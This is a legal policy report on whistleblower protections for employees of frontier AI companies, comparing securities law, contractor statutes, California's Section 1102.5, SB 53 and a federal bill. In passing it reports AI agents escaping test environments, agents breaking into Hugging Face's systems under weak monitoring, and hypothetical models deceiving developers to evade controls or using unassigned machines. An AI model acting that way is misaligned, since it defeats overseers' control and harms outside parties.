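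SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed a prospectus in June 2026. It described the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of the chatbot Grok as "intended to provide users with greater flexibility and control", according to Gadinis. A statement like this would be hard to show to be false. Securities law gives employees the most grounds for a report at companies that make specific promises about safety, which may not be the companies governments most need to hear about.

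### Danger reports by staff of government contractors

Some AI employees may have broader protection because their company sells to the government. The statute that applies to most federal agencies, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The same sentence also covers violations of law "related to a Federal contract", so a company could argue that the danger must relate to the contract too.

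The employee probably has the stronger argument. The SBA, the federal agency for small businesses, lists danger as a separate item in its summary of the law and doesn't mention a contract there. A parallel statute for Defense Department and NASA contractors, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers danger in its own paragraph, while the paragraphs on waste and lawbreaking refer to contracts or grants.

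On this reading, an engineer at a company with a Pentagon contract could tell a congressional committee that one of the company's commercial models might help someone build a biological weapon, and the company could not lawfully fire the engineer for it. An NDA could not remove this protection, because employees cannot waive it by agreement. No court is known to have applied either statute to a frontier AI company, so the engineer would be taking a risk, but these statutes are the best older protection for someone whose employer has not clearly broken any rule.

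The protection excludes anything that employees discover while working for an intelligence agency, where some of the most sensitive uses of AI are likely to be. It also covers only reports to the listed recipients, so a tip to the government's AI testers might not be protected unless the testers also oversaw the contract.

It can also be unclear whether a company is a contractor. In mid-2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement that procurement law treats differently from an ordinary contract, so the company's lawyers could dispute whether the statute applied. Companies can also lose government work. In late February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*.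 Contractors are supposed to tell their employees about these rights in writing, but an engineer who works on a consumer chatbot may not know what the company has signed with the government.

### California's general whistleblower law

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, and Bullock and Arnold call the state's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5, the most important existing protection for these companies' employees. According to the text on the legal reference site FindLaw, it covers reports to any government agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The company does not have to be publicly listed or have a government contract.

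Several details of the law are well suited to employees of AI companies. Employees are protected even if reporting problems is part of their job, so a company cannot argue that a safety tester was only doing routine work. A company also cannot punish an employee for what it believes they "may disclose", which protects someone fired before reporting anything. The law also prohibits punishing an employee for a relative's report, which is relevant in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

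The main limit of section 1102.5 is that the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a law or regulation has been broken. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company, alleging that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His concerns were about Grok and included discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A complaint about bias fits section 1102.5 fairly easily because California has detailed laws against discrimination, but an employee who complains that a chatbot is dangerous in some more general way must be able to connect the complaint to a particular law.

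The statute also leaves out contractors, whom New York's equivalent protects. The Institute for Law & AI says AI companies often use contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. The institute's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says a contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but they would find out only after losing the work.

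### Showing an official a trade secret

An official will usually want evidence, and the best evidence about an AI model is often a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 deals with part of this problem. Under its immunity provision, in the trade-secrets chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

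1. The person makes it in confidence.
2. It goes to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
3. Its only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, such as outside evaluators. Employers must mention it in any confidentiality agreement with their workers, or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither can still sue a worker who wasn't notified, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees.

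A whistleblower would be unlikely to go to prison for trade secret theft even without this immunity. The ordinary federal offence carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and someone who privately shows a test report to an official has no such intent. The immunity matters more in civil cases, where a company could otherwise sue for damages.

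But the immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so the company could still sue a tester who showed secret evidence about a dangerous but lawful model to an official. The provision also covers only trade secret law and does not expressly stop a company from suing for breach of an NDA. It does not excuse an employee who gets the evidence by breaking into files.

The immunity also does not stop a company from firing the employee, who needs one of the other laws for that protection. California's Section 1102.5 is one such law, but it does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. Suppose an engineer gives the state attorney general a secret evaluation as evidence of fraud. Federal law prevents the company from winning a trade secret suit, but the company could claim that it fired the engineer for revealing the secret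 and not for reporting the fraud. The engineer could answer that a disclosure federal law permits does not violate confidentiality. That seems the more sensible view, but a cautious lawyer would probably tell the engineer to describe the fraud first and leave out the technical details until an official demands them.

### Is the existing law enough?

A sceptic could fairly argue that AI employees already have plenty of protection. An engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office can use Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank, section 1102.5 and perhaps a contractor statute. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law, not proof. A company hiding a serious danger will usually have to mislead investors, customers or the government about it, and an employee can report that.

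Some laws are also so broad that they may prohibit dangerous conduct that seems lawful. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law over incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments or attacked outside systems (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If the court finds that the companies violated the law, California employees will be able to report similar conduct as a breach of state law. Even while the case is pending, an employee can cite it as a reason to believe that such conduct is illegal.

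The sceptic is largely right about companies that lie, but the argument is much weaker for a company that tells the truth about a dangerous model or says nothing about it, since silence alone is usually not securities fraud. Finding out whether a new technology breaks an old law can also take years. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts eventually ruled against it, but successors with slightly different technology won in the lower courts until the Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 2005. An AI employee cannot wait six years to learn whether a report was protected, and the harm could happen before then.

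The laws are also poorly coordinated, with different rules on who can receive a report and how soon an employee must file a complaint. An employee who takes evidence of investor fraud to California's attorney general is protected under section 1102.5 but not under Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers external reports only to federal bodies. An employee who waits seven months after a dismissal, hoping the company will reverse it, will miss the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline but not the others. A good lawyer can work through these differences, but employees who need a lawyer before talking to an official will often decide not to report.

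The case of the two OpenAI employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face breach shows the limits of the older laws. Poor monitoring of a model during testing broke no obvious law, and OpenAI's status as a federal contractor was open to dispute. Once the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, an employee could have cited computer-crime statutes, but by then Hugging Face knew about the breach.

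## What does California's SB 53 protect, and where does it stop?

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law widened what employees of frontier AI companies can safely report. It protects staff who work on severe risks when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. It also imposes safety duties on the company, and every employee can safely report a breach of them because section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, already protects reports of lawbreaking. Critics have mostly attacked the limits on danger reports, but reports of breaches will probably matter more often, because an employee can make one without estimating how many people might die.

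### Which companies must comply

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must write a safety framework and run an anonymous reporting channel.

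In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) could name only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is now too short. SpaceX has absorbed xAI, and since the revenue test counts affiliates, xAI very likely qualifies as large. When Anthropic wrote to legislators in support of the bill, it described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, and their newest models have very probably passed the computing threshold too. Outsiders have to guess because the law does not require companies to register or publish their computing totals. Employees who train a model, however, can usually find out how much computing it took.

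SB 53's whistleblower protections cover smaller models only at companies that have also trained a very large one. An OpenAI employee could report a small but dangerous model, but an employee of a startup that has never trained a model that large gets no protection from SB 53, however dangerous the startup's model is. This limit applies to the statement by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, that the protections "do apply to smaller models as well", which he made at a hearing, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

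### Reporting a catastrophic danger

Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
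3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Employees can report before any of these events occurs. The list determines who may report, and those employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) states in a comparison table that SB 53 does not protect reports made before harm occurs. The statute's wording contradicts this, because a report about a risk concerns harm that has not happened yet.

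A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
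- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Without that rule, any news that reduced a company's value by a billion dollars might qualify as a catastrophe.

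Suppose a virologist at a frontier developer finds that a new model can guide a novice in making a dangerous virus, including steps that no public source explains. The company publishes the result honestly, adds a filter, and releases the model as its safety framework allows. The virologist has watched colleagues get past the filter in minutes. The company may well have broken no law, in which case section 1102.5 would not protect the virologist. SB 53 would protect a warning to the state attorney general, because assessing this risk is part of the virologist's job, one outbreak could kill far more than 50 people, and the test results give "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is real.

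The company in this example might never have to tell the state what the virologist knows. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object that the law relies on individual employees to report concrete catastrophic risks from released models, though they may lose their careers over it. Companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but they don't have to update them if they later discover a new danger. They have to report an incident only if it has caused harm or involves a model deceiving its developer.

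### Who can receive a danger report

A covered employee may report a danger to the attorney general, including through the office's existing whistleblower hotline, or to a "federal authority". Inside the company, the employee may report it to their own managers or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

The statute does not define "federal authority". LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress, as does Luskin (2025) in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one, but this ambiguity is harmless because the federal attorney general is a federal authority anyway. SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a danger to California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident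 reports. An employee may still report a violation to the office under section 1102.5.

SB 53 does not protect employees who go public, even when the danger is imminent and officials have done nothing. If the virologist told a newspaper how easily the filter fails, the company could fire the virologist without breaching SB 53. Legislators had a good reason to be careful, because an article that explained how to get past the filter would help the people it is meant to stop. But SB 53 also does not protect employees who warn the public that a safeguard does not work and leave out how to defeat it.

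### Reporting a violation

California has turned safety promises that companies used to make voluntarily into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

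When a company breaches one of these duties, any employee may report it, including people with no safety role. For example, a product engineer might learn that the company skipped a round of outside testing, which it promised in its framework to do before every release, and then published a report stating that the testing took place. The engineer may report both the skipped test and the false statement to any government agency or to a supervisor, even if the model is safe and the engineer has no opinion about its safety. LawAI notes that employees can now, for the first time, correct what companies say about their safety frameworks, although only to the authorities.

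In the cyberattack hypothetical from the start of this report, the tester's report would probably not qualify for protection as a report of danger. The attacks would do tens of millions of dollars of damage, well short of a billion, and a human would be directing them, so the model would not be acting without oversight. But the company also misstated its test results in public. If the statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, the tester could report it as a violation. SB 53 also makes it harder for a large company to say nothing, by requiring it to publish a summary of its assessment results.

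The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would have had a better case under SB 53 than under the older laws. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised monitoring in its framework and was not doing it, the employees could have reported that as a violation, and the law would also have protected their warning to executives. Their case would have been much weaker if the framework was vague about monitoring. The company might not have had to report the break-in itself, because an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

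This dependence on the framework is the main weakness of violation reports. Companies write their own frameworks, and more specific promises give employees more to report, so companies have some of the incentive Bullock and Arnold warned about to write weak policies. A company can also delete a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But every framework must address ten topics listed in the law, and customers and investors may notice if a company commits to very little.

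### Contracts and notices

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban includes enforcement, it also covers agreements signed before 2026. A consent rule like the one alleged in the complaint against OpenAI could not lawfully stop a covered employee from making a danger report.

The ban does not cover non-disparagement clauses that only prohibit public criticism. It also might not protect former employees, because the statute defines a covered employee as "an employee" and does not mention former ones. Someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position in 2024 would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on the ban.

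SB 53 gives covered employees more protection when they reveal trade secrets, because its own ban on retaliation lacks section 1102.5's exception for employees who do so. The virologist can therefore show the attorney general a confidential test report with less fear of retaliation. The company might still sue under trade secret law, since the federal immunity covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. The virologist could respond that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, which seems a strong argument, though an untested one.

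Frontier developers also have to tell covered employees about these rights. They can either post a notice in every workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice and remind remote staff periodically, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have the employee acknowledge it. The second option, unlike the first, requires the company to decide which employees are covered. Anyone who received a notice then has good evidence if the company later argues that they were not covered.

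### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously. It must send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

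The quarterly rule is probably the most valuable part, because it makes it harder for a manager to keep a concern from the directors. If the two OpenAI employees had used a channel like this, the directors would probably have heard about the monitoring problem within about three months.

Some companies had internal channels before the law required them. A letter from the bill's sponsors, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft and argued that the requirement would write an emerging industry norm into law. But a hotline alone does not satisfy SB 53, which also requires monthly updates and reports to directors and leaves most of the remaining design to the company. Companies do not have to publish their notices or describe how their channels work, so outsiders cannot easily check how well they have carried out the notice and channel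 requirements.

LawAI points out that a company could put its reporting channel in the hands of its own lawyers, who owe their loyalty to the company, or of an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report. For example, if only three people saw a test result, a report that describes it probably came from one of them. SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author.

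An employee needs only a "good faith" belief to use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause" for that belief to have a retaliation claim. For example, a junior tester who is sincerely alarmed by a single odd log entry can report it anonymously, even if any experienced colleague could explain the entry. But if the company identifies and fires the tester, they may have no claim under SB 53.

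I don't expect this gap to leave many employees unprotected, because experts disagree so much about AI risk that a worried employee can often point to qualified people who agree with them. It could still deter staff who read the law closely from reporting. Legislators could have closed the gap by protecting every good-faith use of the channel.

SB 53's final wording protects internal reports to a supervisor or to "another covered employee" who can investigate. If the compulsory reporting channel leads to someone in human resources, a company might argue that this person is neither. A court would probably reject an argument that left employees unprotected for using that channel, but earlier drafts avoided the question by referring to "another employee".

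### Who is a covered employee?

Depending on how broadly courts read "covered employee", SB 53 could protect a large share of a company's staff, only its safety team, or only the employees who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI observes that everyone in information security has some responsibility for preventing the theft of model weights, and the whistleblower sections count such a theft as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property loss. (For companies' own incident reports, it counts only if it causes death or injury.) SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally, which favours the broad reading. But employees have to decide whether to report before any court settles the matter, and cautious ones will assume the narrow reading.

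Limiting danger reports to these employees should make the reports better informed, because people whose job is to assess severe risks are the most likely to recognise them. Without this limit, an attorney general's office with few AI experts might spend its time on rumours from employees in unrelated roles, such as sales.

However, the reasonable cause requirement screens out most uninformed reports. The safety team is also not always the first to see a problem. An engineer who maintains the company's computers might notice a model using machines that nobody assigned to it. The engineer could tell a colleague on the safety team, who could then alert the attorney general. SB 53 would protect the colleague, but it would protect the engineer only if the engineer also counted as a covered employee or had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law.

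Contractors are in an even weaker position. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers some of them, but the legislature deliberately removed contractors from the bill, so the argument would probably work only for people who are effectively employees. Outside evaluators have no protection under SB 53 if a company ignores their findings, even though the law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Ganz and Koch note that a nondisclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator or even to the company's board.

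Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53 also does not protect a whistleblower's relatives. If the virologist's spouse works at the same company, SB 53 does not forbid the company from punishing the spouse for the virologist's danger report.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries unprecedented, and objects that the wording implies a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report. It worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can predict how many people a new kind of accident would kill or injure.

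The 50-victim threshold hardly matters for an engineered virus, since an outbreak that spreads at all could easily pass it. But if a model might disable one hospital's systems, an employee could only guess at the number of patients harmed, so the threshold matters a great deal. Whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is foreseeable and material, so Luskin overstates the burden in writing that they would have to show it. Luskin is right, though, that companies will fight over each of these terms in court.

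The single-incident rule excludes harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot contributed to hundreds of suicides over two years, each death would probably be a separate incident. At the September hearing, Wiener said models that try to get children to kill themselves "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". They probably fall outside, since encouraging suicide is not clearly one of the listed crimes either.

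The definition's treatment of attacks directed by people is harder to defend. It covers a model that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent, but not one that helps a criminal gang shut down a power grid, however many people die. The second case is excluded because a human is directing the attack, even though the same is true of the first. Employees who report a risk of the second kind may still be protected if the company's framework covers such attacks and the company has failed to follow it.

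Luskin also criticises the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were legal but made people ill for decades. An employee who fears a lawful military use of a model would have to rely on the federal contractor statutes instead.

### What legislators cut, and why

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected more people than SB 53 does. It counted as employees the corporate officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks. They could have reported any AI model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Contractors' staff could have used the internal reporting channel, and companies would have had to keep its records for seven years. The National Law Review described these clauses as notable steps towards what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. In his veto message, Newsom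 objected to regulating models by size and cost, and did not single out the whistleblower clauses.

Wiener reused much of this text in 2025. The table shows how the protection for danger reports changed across three versions: the March text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the July text analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and the final law.

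| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on severe risks | Employees; a separate clause barred contracts that silenced outside evaluators | Covered employees |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Pattern of harm | No single-incident rule | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
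| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only without meaningful human oversight |

Most of the narrowing came from amendments in early September, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill. In its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns" and listed the removal of contractors among the changes. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said at the hearing that the final amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Wiener's staff told Winshell that the senator had also talked with TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

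TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group objected to writing special whistleblower rules for one industry. They argued that existing law was already robust, and that it protected reports of illegal acts so that everyone would know which reports were covered. They were wrong to claim that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial dangers to public health, because it covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. They also cited a state law on unsafe working conditions, which would do little for someone worried about danger to the public. Their complaint that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective phrase is stronger, but laws protecting federal employees and workers in Illinois already use nearly the same words.

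The amendments did not clarify which workers are protected, because they replaced "employee", a term courts have interpreted for decades, with "covered employee", which no court had interpreted.

The bill's supporters rarely mentioned this change at the hearing. Wiener said that someone at an AI lab who sees something dangerous "should be able to say something without fearing retribution". He did not mention that most staff would now be protected from retaliation only if they could point to a violation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, praised the whistleblower protections and said they had been in the bill since the beginning. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

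SB 1047 banned retaliation only for reports to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, while SB 53 also protects reports to federal authorities and managers about dangers. Many whistleblowers first raise concerns inside their organisation, so this is a substantial improvement for the employees SB 53 covers. Winshell therefore goes too far in concluding that SB 53 offers less protection than SB 1047 on every measure.

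The sponsors' strongest argument was that before SB 53, California had almost no safety rules for AI companies to break. In older industries, they wrote, a safety hazard usually breaks some existing rule, so ordinary whistleblower law protects the person who reports it. SB 53 created some rules for AI companies and gave at least their safety staff a way to report dangers those rules don't cover. Wiener called it a "light touch" bill that balanced safety against innovation, and said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update it.

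## What would the bills before Congress change?

SB 53 lets only a developer's safety staff report a danger that breaks no law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give a similar right to nearly everyone on a company's payroll, in every state, with no minimum number of victims. Senator Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025. LawAI traces the bill to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which helped convince lawmakers that existing law had gaps. Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored it. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, as sponsors of the House companion, H.R. 3460. Neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill.

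### What a worker could report

The bill protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Technology counts as emerging if it roughly matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. Suppose an engineer finds that one stolen password would open the server holding a frontier model's weights. The engineer could report this without estimating how much harm a thief might do. But the definition is about people acquiring a model, so it probably doesn't cover a model that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did.

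An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or regulation connected with developing, deploying or using AI. Breaches of state law do not count, so the federal bill would not protect a worker who reported only that a company had skipped a test promised in its SB 53 framework. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique by two non-profits that want the bill to pass, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend adding state laws on AI. The omission matters little in California, where section 1102.5 already protects such reports, but more for staff in states with weaker laws.

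Under S. 1792, an AI violation can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Under this danger standard, the worker has to report that somebody responded badly to a danger, whereas the law for federal employees protects a report of the danger itself.

Gitau and colleagues say no comparable law imposes this condition. They argue that a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded poorly, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation. The virologist who watched colleagues get past a new filter in minutes would need good grounds for thinking the filter was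 inadequate, but wouldn't have to prove it.

Timing seems a more serious problem. The virologist might discover that a model can guide a novice through making a virus and tell a manager the same day, before the company has had time to respond. If the manager then fires the virologist, the company could argue that the report described a danger but no failure to respond. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the earliest and most useful warnings unprotected. Congress could avoid the question by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

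Even with this flaw, the bill covers many dangers that SB 53 does not. It would probably protect the tester in the cyberattack hypothetical for reporting a danger. OnLabor gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. Such harm is unlikely to be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it is a danger to public health.

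The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring would have had a reasonable case too. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast, which would have been good evidence of a failure to respond. The employees might have had more trouble meeting the "specific" requirement, because they had noticed a missing precaution and the company could say they had not identified any particular danger.

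Congress could get around that difficulty by protecting workers who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. Luskin recommends this in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, citing the complaints about rushed testing of GPT-4o. Workers could then point to a specific rule, but companies would have an incentive to write weak rules, as Bullock and Arnold warned, unless the law set minimum standards for them.

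### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no revenue or computing threshold, so it would protect an engineer at a small startup or a nurse who reports a dangerous AI system at a hospital. It would also protect a freelance tester, whom section 1102.5 and probably SB 53 leave out, from retaliation by the company that paid for the testing.

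Covering former staff is useful because, besides firing, the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". A former employee could argue that this includes cancelling their equity or shutting them out of a tender offer because they made a report.

Under the bill, a worker could report to the attorney general, the appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, the worker could go to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate or deal with the problem. The bill would settle whether a worker may report a danger to Congress, which SB 53 leaves open. It does not protect disclosures to the press or the public.

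The list may also leave out the officials best able to understand a report. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models, but it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as nonregulatory. If a worker took an alarming test result to CAISI, the company could argue that CAISI was neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. The worker could safely give the same result to a member of Congress, but the member's staff would probably have to ask an agency like CAISI what it meant. Naming CAISI in the bill would solve this problem.

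### If the company retaliates

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, which would follow the procedures of a federal law that protects airline workers. Under those procedures, the worker would only need to show that the report contributed to the punishment. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case.

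Workers could misunderstand the bill's deadlines. Gitau and colleagues list a time limit of six years from the retaliation, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, with a maximum of ten. But those limits apply to lawsuits, and a worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. The airline law allows just 90 days for that complaint. Unless Congress clarifies the text, a worker who waits a year to complain might lose the right to sue.

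A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The Labor Department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy, but the company would pay no fine. Gitau and colleagues point out that a payout of $600,000 would matter little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation, and up to a year in prison for individuals who deliberately retaliate, or five years in the worst cases. Fines would probably improve deterrence. Prison terms might reduce the bill's bipartisan support, and Gitau and colleagues do not show that prosecutors often use the state laws on which they model those terms.

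No contract or company policy could waive the worker's rights. A company also could not force a worker to go through arbitration, a private substitute for court, before seeking relief. This also matters to governments, because a lawsuit, unlike arbitration, usually puts the allegations on the public record.

### Contracts, outside testers and equity

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the bill the strongest proposal so far but identify three gaps, each related to how AI companies keep people quiet.

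The first gap is that the bill would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a worker who had made a protected report, but would still let it ask everyone to sign an agreement that appeared to forbid such reports. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Sayidali and colleagues want an AI version of the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on, which makes the agreement itself a violation. The federal bill is weaker on this point than SB 53, which already forbids frontier developers from making such contracts with covered employees.

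The bill also does little for outside testers. It defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it excludes unpaid academics and volunteers who probe a model for weaknesses. Staff of evaluation organisations such as METR would be partly protected. If a METR researcher reported that an AI company had hidden a bad test result, METR could not fire the researcher, because the bill also covers reports of violations by companies other than the employer. But the AI company could cut off METR's access to its models, and METR's managers would know this when deciding how to treat the next concern. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose protecting anyone to whom a company grants access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

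Some limits on outsiders are reasonable, since a company has to be able to suspend an account being used to extract dangerous information. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be fair grounds for losing access. A court would have to decide whether the company was enforcing its terms or punishing the outsider for a finding. Courts already face much the same question when a company says it fired a whistleblower for poor performance.

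The last gap is equity, which the bill does not mention. A court might read "back pay" and "any other appropriate remedy" broadly enough to include lost shares, or might decide that the value of shares in a private company is too speculative. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent California ruling that stock options were not wages. Salary makes up roughly $240,000 to $310,000 of the median Anthropic engineer's $557,000 in annual pay. If double back pay covered only salary, the engineer would receive $480,000 to $620,000 for a year out of work, close to full pay. The bill might therefore adequately compensate an engineer who lost a year's income, but it could fall far short for someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position, who stood to lose equity from past work. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence that names equity clawbacks as unlawful retaliation.

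Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill does not mention immigration status, although many foreign staff hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. A decision that arrives months later will be of limited help to a worker who has had to leave the country. They suggest letting such workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. The bill also offers no financial reward for a useful tip.

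### Vagueness, trade secrets and lawsuits

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 complained that its danger standard was subjective. That complaint would be more justified against S. 1792. The bill defines AI very broadly, including any system "designed to think or act like a human", and excludes only common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. It does not define "appropriately respond". A careful employer would find it hard to know in advance which complaints the law protected.

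Supporters can answer that "substantial and specific danger" has decades of case law behind it, as Gitau and colleagues note. That case law is a good defence of the danger standard, but not of the words Congress would add to it. The companies and the whistleblower groups both have an interest in a clearer definition of "appropriately respond".

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that lawmakers can design protections to avoid the risk that a disgruntled employee might leak trade secrets. S. 1792 partly does this by limiting who may receive a report and protecting only a "lawful act". It would not protect an employee who breaks into a colleague's files or sends code to a rival.

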